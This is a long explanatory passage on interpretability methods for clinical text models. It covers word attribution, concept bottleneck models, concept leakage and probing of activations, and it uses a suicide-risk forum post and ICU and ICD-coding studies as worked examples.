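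Scores also leave out the decision rule. Suppose one model gives the label "ideation" only when a post satisfies both item 1 and item 2 of the C-SSRS, and another gives it when a post satisfies either. For a post that satisfies both, each item gets a Shapley value of one half under either rule. The clinician cannot tell from the scores whether the label would still apply if she decided that the model had misread item 1, which may be what she wants to know. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

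### Baselines and conflicting methods

Every score is a comparison with an alternative text, called the baseline, which a developer has to choose. In the example above, the baseline was an empty text with a risk score of 0.10, and the scores for "not suicidal" added up to +0.05. If the baseline is instead a typical post on the crisis board, with an average risk score of 0.60, the scores must add up to −0.45. The phrase now appears to lower the risk a great deal instead of raising it slightly, although the text and the model's output are the same. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the baseline changes. Text has no natural baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all zeros but admit that this is not a valid input for a text model.

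Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. The table shows the results of three methods on the four risk scores for "not suicidal". The LIME results are calculated assuming that each of the four versions of the phrase appears once and that each deleted word halves a version's weight.

| Method | "suicidal" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from the full text | +0.05 | −0.65 |
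| LIME | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| Shapley values | +0.375 | −0.325 |

All three rows are correct calculations from the same numbers, but Shapley values rank "suicidal" first and the other two methods rank "not" first. Deletion measures each word's effect only when the other word is present. Shapley values average the effect with and without the other word, and LIME falls in between because it gives more weight to copies close to the original. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct without first stating what each one assumes.

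*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often explanation methods disagree on real models. It compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a classifier of news sentences, it took each method's 11 top-scoring words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words held the same rank in both lists. This is a strict measure, and some related methods agreed more when rank was ignored. Two that both use gradients shared 61% of their top words. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had run into conflicting explanations at work. In a follow-up study, other participants were shown pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A clinician has even less basis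 than they did for choosing between two conflicting heat maps.

### Whether the scores track the model

Even if several methods agreed, they could all misdescribe the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a minimal test, which replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. Randomizing the weights erases everything the model learned, so an explanation that looks the same afterward cannot depend on it. A companion test compares explanations from a normally trained model with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two methods for images, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave explanations that did not depend on the weights or the training data.

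Later work qualified this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found, in its image tests, that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including integrated gradients, responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task and the data, and guided backpropagation passed its modified version of the test. Passing the check shows only that the scores depend on the model's weights, not that they rank the words correctly.

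Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, put attention displays to a harder test. They trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on several tasks. Two used hospital discharge summaries, one to detect a diagnosis code for diabetes and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia. They reasoned that if attention explains the output, it should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the output. On the two medical tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients, one such measure, was only 0.38 to 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. In one film review, they could shift the attention from "waste" to "was" while the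 prediction stayed at 0.01. Summaries that the model labelled as diabetic were an exception. Moving the attention did change the output there, probably because a few telltale words decided those cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the second experiment. A network learns its attention weights along with its other parameters, so swapping them by hand for each text breaks the model. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. In their own test, they trained whole models to use different attention, then passed the weights to a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.753 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, with the original attention weights. It scored 0.503 with the different weights and 0.404 when every word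 counted equally, so the original attention had evidently picked out useful words. On the anaemia task, however, the different weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931), so the display could have highlighted other words without any loss of accuracy.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test in which Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. Attention combined with gradients identified the important words better than attention alone.

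These results are dated because they come from networks far smaller than current language models. Tests on newer models give a mixed picture. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, an open language model, as it answered 120 general-knowledge questions. For 91% of the output tokens tested, deleting the top-scoring words first affected the output more than deleting words in random order, so the scores carried real information. Integrated gradients is also supposed to guarantee that the scores add up to the actual change in output. Even with 200 integration steps, their total was typically off by 47%, mainly because OLMoE switches between internal sub-networks as the input changes.

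*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) found that attribution methods agreed well with one another but poorly with the effects of intervening on the model. The scores were much better than chance at detecting an inserted sentiment (0.792, where chance is 0.5), but barely better when something had been removed (0.520). If this carries over to clinical text, attribution would help least when the decisive fact is an omission, such as a note that never mentions past attempts. Xie scored features inside the model rather than words, so the result is only indirect evidence about highlighted text.

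*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because gradients measure how a model responds to tiny changes, which may not predict how it responds when a person edits a sentence. Methods that delete words avoid this problem but feed the model broken text unlike its training data.

### When the model writes a paragraph

For the charity's model, a developer can explain the probability of a single label. When a model writes a paragraph, each token is a separate prediction to explain, and it becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the model writes that the post's author has "active but non-specific suicidal thoughts". Attribution may assign much of the credit for "thoughts" to the model's own word "suicidal", which makes "thoughts" easy to predict. This correctly explains how the model predicted one token, but the clinician wants to know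 which sentence of the post led to the statement.

Nguyen measured how large this effect can be. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting markers. A reader who concludes from these scores that the prompt hardly mattered commits what Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy". The remedy is to hold the generated text fixed and divide the credit among the words of the prompt alone. Doing this replaced about half of the five top-ranked prompt words. The ranking also depended on whether the developer explained a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability, although both always favour the same output. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, and a clinical summary gives the model far more of its own text to draw on.

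One response is to trace influence through the generated text back to the source, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) did for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In tests that deleted whole sentences, this method beat standard scoring in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. But deletion tests can mislead because, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out, a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. If a developer deletes "no chest pain" from a note, the model may still write "no chest pain" in the summary because summaries usually include it.

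### Long notes

The forum post has 32 words, so exact Shapley values would require the model's output for 2³², or about 4.3 billion, versions of it. Developers instead use approximations such as Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP, which samples some of the versions and fits a linear formula, much as LIME does. Even approximations can require many runs for long documents. Adding the words of a 6,000-word summary one at a time, in a single random order, takes 6,000 runs of the model, and one order gives a poor estimate of the average over all orders. Integrated gradients need far fewer runs but require access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

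In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) used discharge summaries, often more than 6,000 tokens long, to predict whether patients with kidney stones would stay in hospital longer than the median. They report that deleting random words from such notes produces ungrammatical text and spreads the scores over words of no clinical interest, so they let LIME delete only extracted keywords and the names of clinical entities. On 20 correctly classified long stays, removing the top-scoring words then lowered the model's confidence somewhat more than it did without this filter (0.668 against 0.742 on a measure where lower is better). The gain is modest and the sample small. The filter can also hide shortcuts the model uses, because excluded words never receive a score and shortcuts often lie in the boilerplate that such filters aim to remove.

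Even if a heatmap darkens only 1% of a 6,000-token note, the clinician has to read 60 fragments scattered over many pages. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to follow hundreds of contributing features, so LIME limits the number of words it reports. A short list is readable, but for a long note it may leave out most of what influenced the output.

### Finding shortcuts

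Word-level attribution works best when the model's fault is relying on a particular word. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts came from the same collection, so accuracy alone could not reveal the problem. Similarly, Sundararajan and colleagues found a question classifier that treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

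The clinical equivalents would be a template phrase that one clinic pastes into its notes, or the name of a hospital that treats sicker patients. In the forum case, the equivalent is the heading "Crisis". A developer can interpret any of these without a clinical concept or a decision rule. If the same odd word is highlighted in post after post, the developer can change it and check whether the label changes.

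A model may be relying on a shortcut even if none of the highlighted words look suspicious. Nguyen summarizes a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at identifying spurious features. The proof does not show that this usually happens. Some shortcuts also don't correspond to any particular word. If a model has learned that hurried, misspelled notes come from the emergency department, the signal is spread over the whole text.

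### Grouping word scores by symptom

Because Shapley values are additive, a developer can sum them by symptom and show the clinician a few totals instead of shaded words. In this invented display for the forum post, the model's risk score rises from 0.10 for an empty text to 0.70 for the post under its "Crisis" heading.

| Group | Words | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to be dead (item 1) | "wish", "not wake up" | +0.08 |
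| Suicidal thoughts (item 2) | "killing myself" | +0.05 |
| Method, intent or plan (items 3 to 5) | "haven't thought about how" | −0.03 |
| Protective factor | "my sister" | −0.02 |
| No clinical concept | "Crisis" and all other words | +0.52 |

This is much easier to read than a heat map, and the last row exposes the shortcut. A designer is most likely to remove that row, though, because it has no clinical meaning. Without it, the clinician would see four familiar concepts with plausible signs and would not know that they account for only 0.08 of the 0.60 rise.

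As with the SNOMED CT terms, the translation into clinical concepts happens after the prediction, so the word scores still depend on the chosen method and baseline. Negation also remains a problem. If "not" and "suicidal" both count toward "suicidal thoughts", their total is +0.05, the same as in the second row of the table. The display is then identical for a patient who has thought about killing herself and one who denies it.

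The developer can instead define the groups first and treat each one as a single feature, so that the program removes whole phrases at a time. The resulting scores can differ from the sums of the word scores. Suppose the risk rises by 0.60 only when three particular words are all present. Each word scores 0.20, so two that belong to the same symptom add up to 0.40. Treated as one feature, the pair scores 0.30, because it shares the credit equally with the remaining word. Grouping first also makes exact calculation fast, since five groups need only 32 versions of the post.

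## Models that decide through clinical concepts

A developer can build a model that first predicts clinical concepts and then calculates the label from them. If the design works, the concepts the clinician sees are a step in the model's calculation. By contrast, adding up word scores by symptom translates them into clinical terms only after the model has produced its label.

### Process knowledge-infused learning

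Roy and colleagues built a model of this kind around a clinical scale. Their method, process knowledge-infused learning, labels a post in four steps:

1. A language model turns the post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. The same model turns the wording of each scale item into an embedding.
3. The program calculates how similar the post is to each item and counts the item as satisfied if the similarity reaches that item's threshold.
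4. A fixed rule turns the satisfied items into a label.

In symbols, a label applies to post x when

∏ⱼ [ S(e(x), e(Cⱼ)) ≥ θⱼ ] = 1

The product runs over the items Cⱼ that the label requires. Here e is the embedding, S is the similarity and θⱼ is the threshold for item j. Each bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one failed item makes the product 0. S can be the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers also tried a Gaussian kernel, whose value shrinks as the embeddings move apart.

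With invented numbers, the forum post might come out like this:

| C-SSRS item | Similarity | Threshold | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | 0.74 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2. Non-specific suicidal thoughts | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 3. Thoughts with a method, no plan or intent | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 4. Some intent, no specific plan | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 5. Specific plan and intent | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0 |
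| 6. Aborted or self-interrupted attempt | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0 |

"Attempt" and "behavior" both require item 3, so their products are 0. "Ideation" requires items 1 and 2, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. The product for "indication" is also 1, but the program checks the labels from most to least severe and stops at "ideation".

This stage learns little besides the thresholds, six for the C-SSRS and nine for the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. The researchers searched for the thresholds that gave the smallest error between the predicted and correct labels, using two procedures. One tries values from −1 to 1 at intervals of 0.001. The other, Newton's method, uses the slope and curvature of the error to reach a good value in fewer steps.

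To point the clinician to evidence, the program splits each post into fragments of up to three sentences and tests every fragment against the items. This helps with a long post, but the forum post has only three sentences and could remain a single fragment. The clinician would then have to find the relevant sentence herself.

If the clinician decides that the model misread item 2, she can work out that the label should drop to "indication", but she cannot check the step from text to item in the same way. The model counted item 2 as satisfied because 0.69 is more than 0.62, and the 0.69 comes from a neural network without an explanation.

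Similarity is also a poor test of whether a statement is true of the patient. "I have thought about how" and "I haven't thought about how" are about the same thing, so both may be close to item 3. Roy and colleagues noticed that ordinary language models consistently had trouble with negation. Their own models struggled to tell casual remarks from serious ones. For example, one Reddit user wrote about wanting to kill themselves out of boredom in class, and only much later in the post described a genuine clinical problem.

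### The data, the rule and the expert ratings

Roy and colleagues first labelled the 448 Reddit posts in the suicide data by machine, using the same kind of similarity score with every threshold set at 0.5. Three experts then reviewed each label, changed 235 of them (52%), and recorded which scale items they had relied on. The experts' agreement with each other was high (0.84).

The new dataset contains only those 235 posts, all of which the untuned method had mislabelled, so results on it may not carry over to ordinary forum posts.

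On this dataset, the method improved performance by up to 14% over language models fine-tuned without the scale. On PRIMATE, a set of depression posts, the gain was up to 23%. A different design had the best result on the suicide data and the highest accuracy on PRIMATE. The researchers asked Text-Davinci-003, a large general-purpose model of the time, whether the post satisfied each item, then applied the same rule to its answers. This version needs no thresholds, and a developer today would probably start with it. The clinician can still follow the rule, but she depends on the model's unexplained yes or no for each item.

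The rule can also be wrong. For PRIMATE, the study's rule labelled a post "depression" if it satisfied at least one PHQ-9 item. Clinicians score each of the nine items from 0 to 3 by how often the symptom has bothered the patient over the past two weeks, then add up the scores. A common cut-off for probable depression is 10 out of 27. The study's rule counts a post that mentions only poor sleep as depression, although a clinician would score that symptom at most 3.

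The figures of 70% and 47%, which Roy and colleagues summarize as agreement with users, are experts' statements of how often they found an explanation beneficial. The experts compared the new explanations with highlighted words from an ordinary model. They had also helped build the dataset, so they had already spent time matching posts to scale items. The researchers told them that humans had written the new explanations and that language models had produced the others. The stated purpose was to control for bias, but anyone who trusts people more than software would then favour the new method. Agreement of 0.72 between raters does not remove this problem, because they all received the same false information. A fairer test would have hidden the source of both kinds of explanation or swapped the descriptions for half the raters, though the ratings would still measure only how plausible the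 explanations seemed.

*A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the questionnaire but drops the fixed rule. Its model has nine attention blocks, one for each PHQ-9 question. Each block weighs the post's words by their relevance to its question, and a small neural network combines the nine results into a label. For one post, an existing mental health model picked out words that answered one PHQ-9 question, while the new model picked out words that answered five. This design avoids a crude scoring rule, but the clinician can no longer work out what the label would be if she struck out a question. It also relies on attention weights as explanations, which Jain and Wallace had reason to doubt.

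### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model learns the final step from data instead of taking it from a guideline. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, and one of their examples identified arthritis by first predicting features of an X-ray such as a narrowed joint space. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the two stages as

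ĉ = g(x)  and  ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g turns the input x into a score for each concept, and f turns those scores into the answer. In the strict version, f receives nothing except the concept scores. Training needs the correct concepts as well as the correct answer for each example. It minimizes

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

Suppose the charity trains such a model on three C-SSRS items and f is a logistic formula:

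risk = σ(−3 + 1.5c₁ + 3c₂ + 2c₃)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a new post, the concept scores are 0.9 for a wish to be dead, 0.8 for suicidal thoughts and 0.1 for a method. The weighted sum is 0.95, which gives a risk of 72%. The clinician reads the post and sees that the sentence about suicide quotes a song. She sets c₂, the score for suicidal thoughts, to 0, which lowers the sum to −1.45 and the risk to 19%. She can make this correction only if she can tell that a concept is wrong, so the display still needs to link each concept to a sentence.

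Concepts are often related, which complicates corrections. A patient with no suicidal thoughts cannot have a suicide plan, but setting one concept to zero leaves the other unchanged. Narain and colleagues tried adjusting every other concept in proportion to its correlation with the corrected one:

new cⱼ = old cⱼ + Corr(cⱼ, cₖ) × change in cₖ

This fixed more errors in their tests. It also uses what is usual among other patients to change scores that the clinician did not edit.

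### Concept leakage

The charity's model relied on the heading "Crisis" because that heading predicted the label. A strict bottleneck has no concept for the heading, but training still rewards a correct final answer. The model can still use the heading by giving item 2 a higher score whenever the heading is "Crisis". Suppose the same text scores 0.80 on item 2 under "Crisis" and 0.45 under "Sleep". The formula above then gives a risk of 72% under "Crisis" and 48% under "Sleep". The clinician sees only a score for "suicidal thoughts" and assumes that it reflects what the person wrote.

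This is concept leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning. The answer is still computed exactly from the concept scores, but the concept's name no longer describes what its score contains. Leakage also makes corrections less predictable, because f was trained on scores that contain the extra information. When the clinician enters a plain 0 or 1, she removes that information along with the error.

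One measure compares how much the predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] ÷ H(y))

I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the predicted score for item 2 reduces uncertainty about the final label more than the true presence of item 2 does, the extra information must come from something other than item 2. The measure requires reliable labels for the true concepts, which few clinical datasets have.

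### A bottleneck for intensive care records

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is severe lung failure that heart failure or excess fluid does not fully explain. It is hard to find in old hospital records because doctors often fail to recognize or record it. Narain and colleagues built a bottleneck model to identify it in the records of 1,953 intensive care patients. An expert reviewer judged that 1,030 of them had ARDS.

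The first version used 14 concepts predicted from measurements and diagnosis codes, mostly scores for failure of particular organs. The second added eight yes-or-no concepts, such as pneumonia, cardiac failure and shadows on both lungs, which the language model Llama 3 extracted from clinical notes. Accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.79. Missed cases fell from 77 to 22, while false alarms rose from 46 to 55.

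An incomplete list of concepts can lead to a wrong diagnosis. The first version, which had no concept for cardiac failure, wrongly diagnosed ARDS in a patient with poor organ scores and influenza. The second version included a cardiac failure concept drawn from the notes and changed the answer. In another case, Llama wrongly reported a cardiac arrest and the model missed ARDS. Correcting that one concept produced the right diagnosis.

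Llama often marked concepts as present when they were absent. It read the notes in chunks, and a "yes" for any chunk counted as a "yes" for the patient. Measured against expert labels, it found 97% of pneumonia cases, but only 56% of the patients it marked as having pneumonia had it. Of those it marked as having pancreatitis, only 24% had it. A clinician who takes the displayed concepts as facts about the patient would often be misled, even when the final diagnosis is correct.

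One of the eight concepts is "overall impression of ARDS". Explaining that a patient has ARDS because the notes give an impression of ARDS gives the clinician very little information. Adding this concept alone raised the model's accuracy to 0.73, but adding pneumonia alone raised it to 0.76, so the gain did not depend entirely on the circular concept.

Narain and colleagues argue that the notes reduce leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the labels. But the expert assigned the labels by reading free-text notes, radiology reports and heart scans, the same kinds of document that Llama read. Discharge summaries also state final diagnoses and are written at discharge, so the model could not use them while the patient was still in intensive care.

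Their main evidence for lower leakage is that mutual information between the true and predicted diagnoses rose from 0.08 to 0.21. This measures prediction quality, and a leaky model could score well on it. On the direct measure given above, they report no material difference. Averaging their published values over the 14 original concepts gives 0.012 without the notes and 0.020 with them, both small on a scale from 0 to 1. A second measure of how much concepts reveal about one another fell for 10 of the 12 organ scores. The evidence is mixed, and neither measure covers the eight concepts taken from the notes.

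Their test of corrections is also weaker than it looks. For patients the second model had misclassified, replacing three concepts with their true values fixed 18 of 22 missed cases and 45 of 55 false alarms. Replacing them with the averages for all training patients, which contain no information about the individual, fixed 17 of the missed cases and 10 of the false alarms. Using the true values therefore made a large difference for false alarms but almost none for missed cases. The researchers chose the three concepts that had fixed the most errors when corrected one at a time, and they edited only cases they already knew were wrong. A clinician does not know which cases are wrong, so she also needs to know how often an edit would make a correct prediction wrong.

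### ShifaMind and the width of the bottleneck

*SHIFAMIND* (Sved and Lu, 2026) applied the idea to a larger task. Hospitals assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) to each admission, mainly for billing and statistics. ShifaMind reads a discharge summary and uses 160 named concepts to choose among 50 common codes. The dataset covers 113,918 admissions.

The models were compared on macro-F1, which averages performance over the codes so that rare codes count as much as common ones. A plain concept bottleneck scored 0.164. ShifaMind scored 0.712, about the same as the best conventional model, LAAT, which scored 0.711. Sved and Lu conclude that changing the form of the bottleneck can preserve both accuracy and interpretability, but the equations suggest a different interpretation.

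Both designs begin with p, a summary of the note in 768 numbers. The plain bottleneck calculates

ĉ = σ(W₁p + b₁)  and then  code scores = W₂ĉ + b₂

so everything it knows about the note must fit into 160 concept scores. ShifaMind calculates

z = LayerNorm(g ⊙ q)  and then  code scores = W₃z + b₃

Here q is another list of 768 numbers, the average of what 160 concept "queries" extract from the note. The gate g, which depends on both p and q, multiplies each number in q by a value between 0 and 1. LayerNorm then rescales the result, so the code scores depend on 768 unnamed numbers.

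ShifaMind also calculates 160 concept scores for the clinician to inspect, using the same formula for ĉ as the plain bottleneck, but it doesn't use those scores to choose the codes. If the display shows a score of 0.9 for "insulin" and the clinician changes it to 0, every code stays the same. The scores are a separate prediction about the note, so they could be right about the patient even if the codes are based on something else.

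The concept queries improve performance slightly. When Sved and Lu removed them by replacing q with p, macro-F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.689. Most of the improvement over 0.164 remains without any concepts, and probably comes from passing 768 numbers to the final step instead of 160.

A masking test gives more direct evidence. For 917 correct predictions, the researchers hid the words for the five concepts most strongly correlated with the diagnosis. The probability of that diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, while the probabilities of other diagnoses in the same note fell by 0.020. In 31% of cases, the probability of the target diagnosis did not fall further than those of the others. The test shows that relevant words affect the model's predictions, but one would expect the same of a conventional model. Sved and Lu acknowledge that the test does not establish that each query represents the concept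 it was named after.

They also report that the model both predicted the diagnosis and supported it with a relevant concept for 70% of true diagnoses, compared with 15% for the plain bottleneck. A model that misses most diagnoses cannot score well on this measure, so much of the gap reflects a difference in accuracy. No clinicians evaluated the explanations.

### Who chooses the concepts, and what a short list costs

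The main appeal of Roy and colleagues' approach is that a published scale gives the designer a list of concepts that clinicians already accept. Without such a scale, someone has to draw up the list. Sved and Lu chose their 160 concepts so that each billing code had at least one, and kept only those found in at least 1% of a sample of 10,000 notes. This cutoff gives the model enough examples to learn from, but it excludes rare findings, which can be decisive for a diagnosis.

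Some of the concepts are too vague to explain anything, such as "elevated", "decreased" and "chest". Others nearly repeat the answer, such as "gout", which is also one of the 50 codes. A rule-based program supplied the training labels by looking for each word and checking for nearby negations such as "denies". A clinician who sees "elevated" therefore learns that the word probably occurs in the note, but not what was elevated.

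If the concept list lacks information the task requires, a model with a strict bottleneck must either work without it or encode it in another concept. The designer can also add a channel that isn't tied to named concepts, as ShifaMind does in effect, but then the concepts no longer fully explain the answer.

How much accuracy a model loses when it is restricted to a strict list of concepts depends on how well the list covers the task. In the ARDS study, the bottleneck model lost no measurable accuracy. It reached 0.79, as did a conventional neural network, a random forest and a boosted-tree model that received the same measurements and the concepts from the notes. The study's question was narrow, and the researchers had picked the concepts to fit it.

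For ICD-10 coding, the fall from 0.711 to 0.164 may overstate how much worse the plain bottleneck performs. Sved and Lu trained each model only once and applied a fixed cut-off of 0.5 to all of them, which penalizes a model whose scores run low. LAAT still did much better on macro-AUC, which needs no cut-off (0.947 against 0.699, where chance is 0.5). Better concept labels might also have helped the plain bottleneck, which learned from labels that a word search produced.

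### Steerling-8B: named concepts inside a general language model

Unlike the ARDS and coding models, which choose from fixed sets of answers, Steerling-8B writes text. The company Guide Labs released it in 2026. It has about 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked words within a block in any order instead of always writing the next word.

According to the technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a concept module sits between the main network and the layer that chooses words. For each token, the network produces a list of numbers h, and the module splits it into three parts:

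h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, which the model learned from labelled text. The part u does the same for concepts the model discovered without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) puts their number at about 100,000. Whatever remains is the residual, ε. The layer that chooses words is linear, so the score for a possible token y also splits exactly:

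score of y = k·Wᵧ + u·Wᵧ + ε·Wᵧ

A developer can see how much each named concept added to the score, and doesn't need to choose a baseline or take samples. Word-level attribution methods cannot be this precise.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says its module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is too strong. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts fail to cover, so the three parts always add up to the original h. In ordinary use, the module sorts the network's information without blocking any of it. Training discourages the model from leaving too much in the residual, partly by randomly dropping it so that the model cannot depend on it.

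To measure how well this worked, the technical report adds up the absolute contributions of the parts on held-out text. Concepts supplied 87.6% of the total and the residual 12.4%. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, gives over 84%. Both figures combine named and discovered concepts. For example, if named concepts add 1.0 to a token's score, discovered concepts add 2.5 and the residual adds 0.5, the concept share is 87.5%, but named concepts supplied only a quarter of the total.

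Guide Labs names the discovered concepts afterwards, by looking at which tokens each concept promotes most strongly and labelling it if those tokens share a theme. Examples include British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score from 0 to 1, most discovered concepts fall between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the concepts named in advance. If a clinician asked why the model had written a sentence, much of the answer might lie in discovered concepts like these.

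Leakage is possible here too. The technical report gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. The concept's numerical contribution would still be exact, but its name would not fully describe what it contains. To discourage leakage, the developers replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones during training, at every step at first and less often later.

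The module appears to reduce general ability only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Since the module lets the whole of h through, this result is only weak evidence of how much ability a model would lose with a strict bottleneck of named concepts.

The concept list covers many subjects besides medicine. The developers started from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. A language model tagged short passages, a program grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and a language model named the clusters. After filtering and merging, 33,732 concepts remained, including "Careers in sales and support" and "Blockchain-based digital assets". About 38% belong to science and 8%, or roughly 2,700, to medicine. Some psychological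 concepts are grouped separately, with philosophy and religion.

Basu and colleagues tested whether editing the concepts could correct the model's triage errors. They describe the same list as "33,732 supervised medical concepts", but the developers' account contradicts this. The mistake affects how to interpret the test, because a poor result with a general list does not show how a model trained on clinical concepts would perform.

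In a blind comparison, raters saw the words most strongly associated with each of 34 of the concepts and scored how well different names fitted. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the machine-written names summarize the words sensibly, but clinicians need more than that from a concept.

Most of the named concepts are topics. In the technical report's explanation of an answer about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the top concepts include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe what the answer is about and how it addresses the reader, but not why it advises caution. The clinical equivalent would be a concept called "suicidal thoughts" that is active both for a patient who reports them and for one who denies them, whereas a C-SSRS item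 has to distinguish the two.

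## Clinical concepts found inside trained language models

Most language models have no layer of named concepts like the one in Steerling-8B, but training may still have produced clinical concepts inside them. Researchers look for these concepts in a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes for each token. If the charity's engineer found a pattern in these numbers that tracked item 2 of the C-SSRS, she could show the clinician whether a post produced that pattern, without rebuilding the model.

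### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. The engineer collects posts that experts have marked for item 2, runs each one through the model and saves the activations h from one layer. She then fits a weight for every number in h:

P(item 2 present) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe works on new posts, the activations contain information that separates posts with item 2 from posts without it.

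A probe finds only the concept the engineer asks for, and it needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Khosravi, in *Beyond Explainability*, gives the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that responds both to air around the lung and to fluid around it. The autoencoder rewrites h as a longer list f, in which only a few entries are above zero for any token, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

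f = ReLU(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = f W_dec + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights W and the constants b. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty for active entries)

so the autoencoder has to rebuild h accurately while using few entries. Some versions simply keep the K largest entries. Each entry of f is a feature, and its row in W_dec is the direction it adds to the activations. A person or another language model then names the feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

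A concept can be readable from the activations without affecting the output. In the forum case, the label depended on the heading "Crisis", but the words "killing myself" in the post still left traces in the activations. A probe could detect item 2 almost perfectly from those traces even if nothing later in the network used them. Showing a score of 97% for item 2 beside the label would then be a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

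To find out whether the model uses a concept, the engineer has to change the activations and watch the output. This is steering, and its simplest form adds a direction v with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If adding the direction for item 2 makes "ideation" more likely, and adding a random direction of the same size does not, then the later layers respond to the item 2 direction. This does not prove that the direction determined the original label, because a large α can push the activations to values that no real post produces.

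### From symptoms to a question about pre-eclampsia

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, reached a clinical answer. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asks for one other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances", which can be a sign of severe pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder with high blood pressure.

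The researchers first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features stand in for part of each layer. For this prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, discarded the weak links, and grouped similar features by hand. The result, an attribution graph, shows this path:

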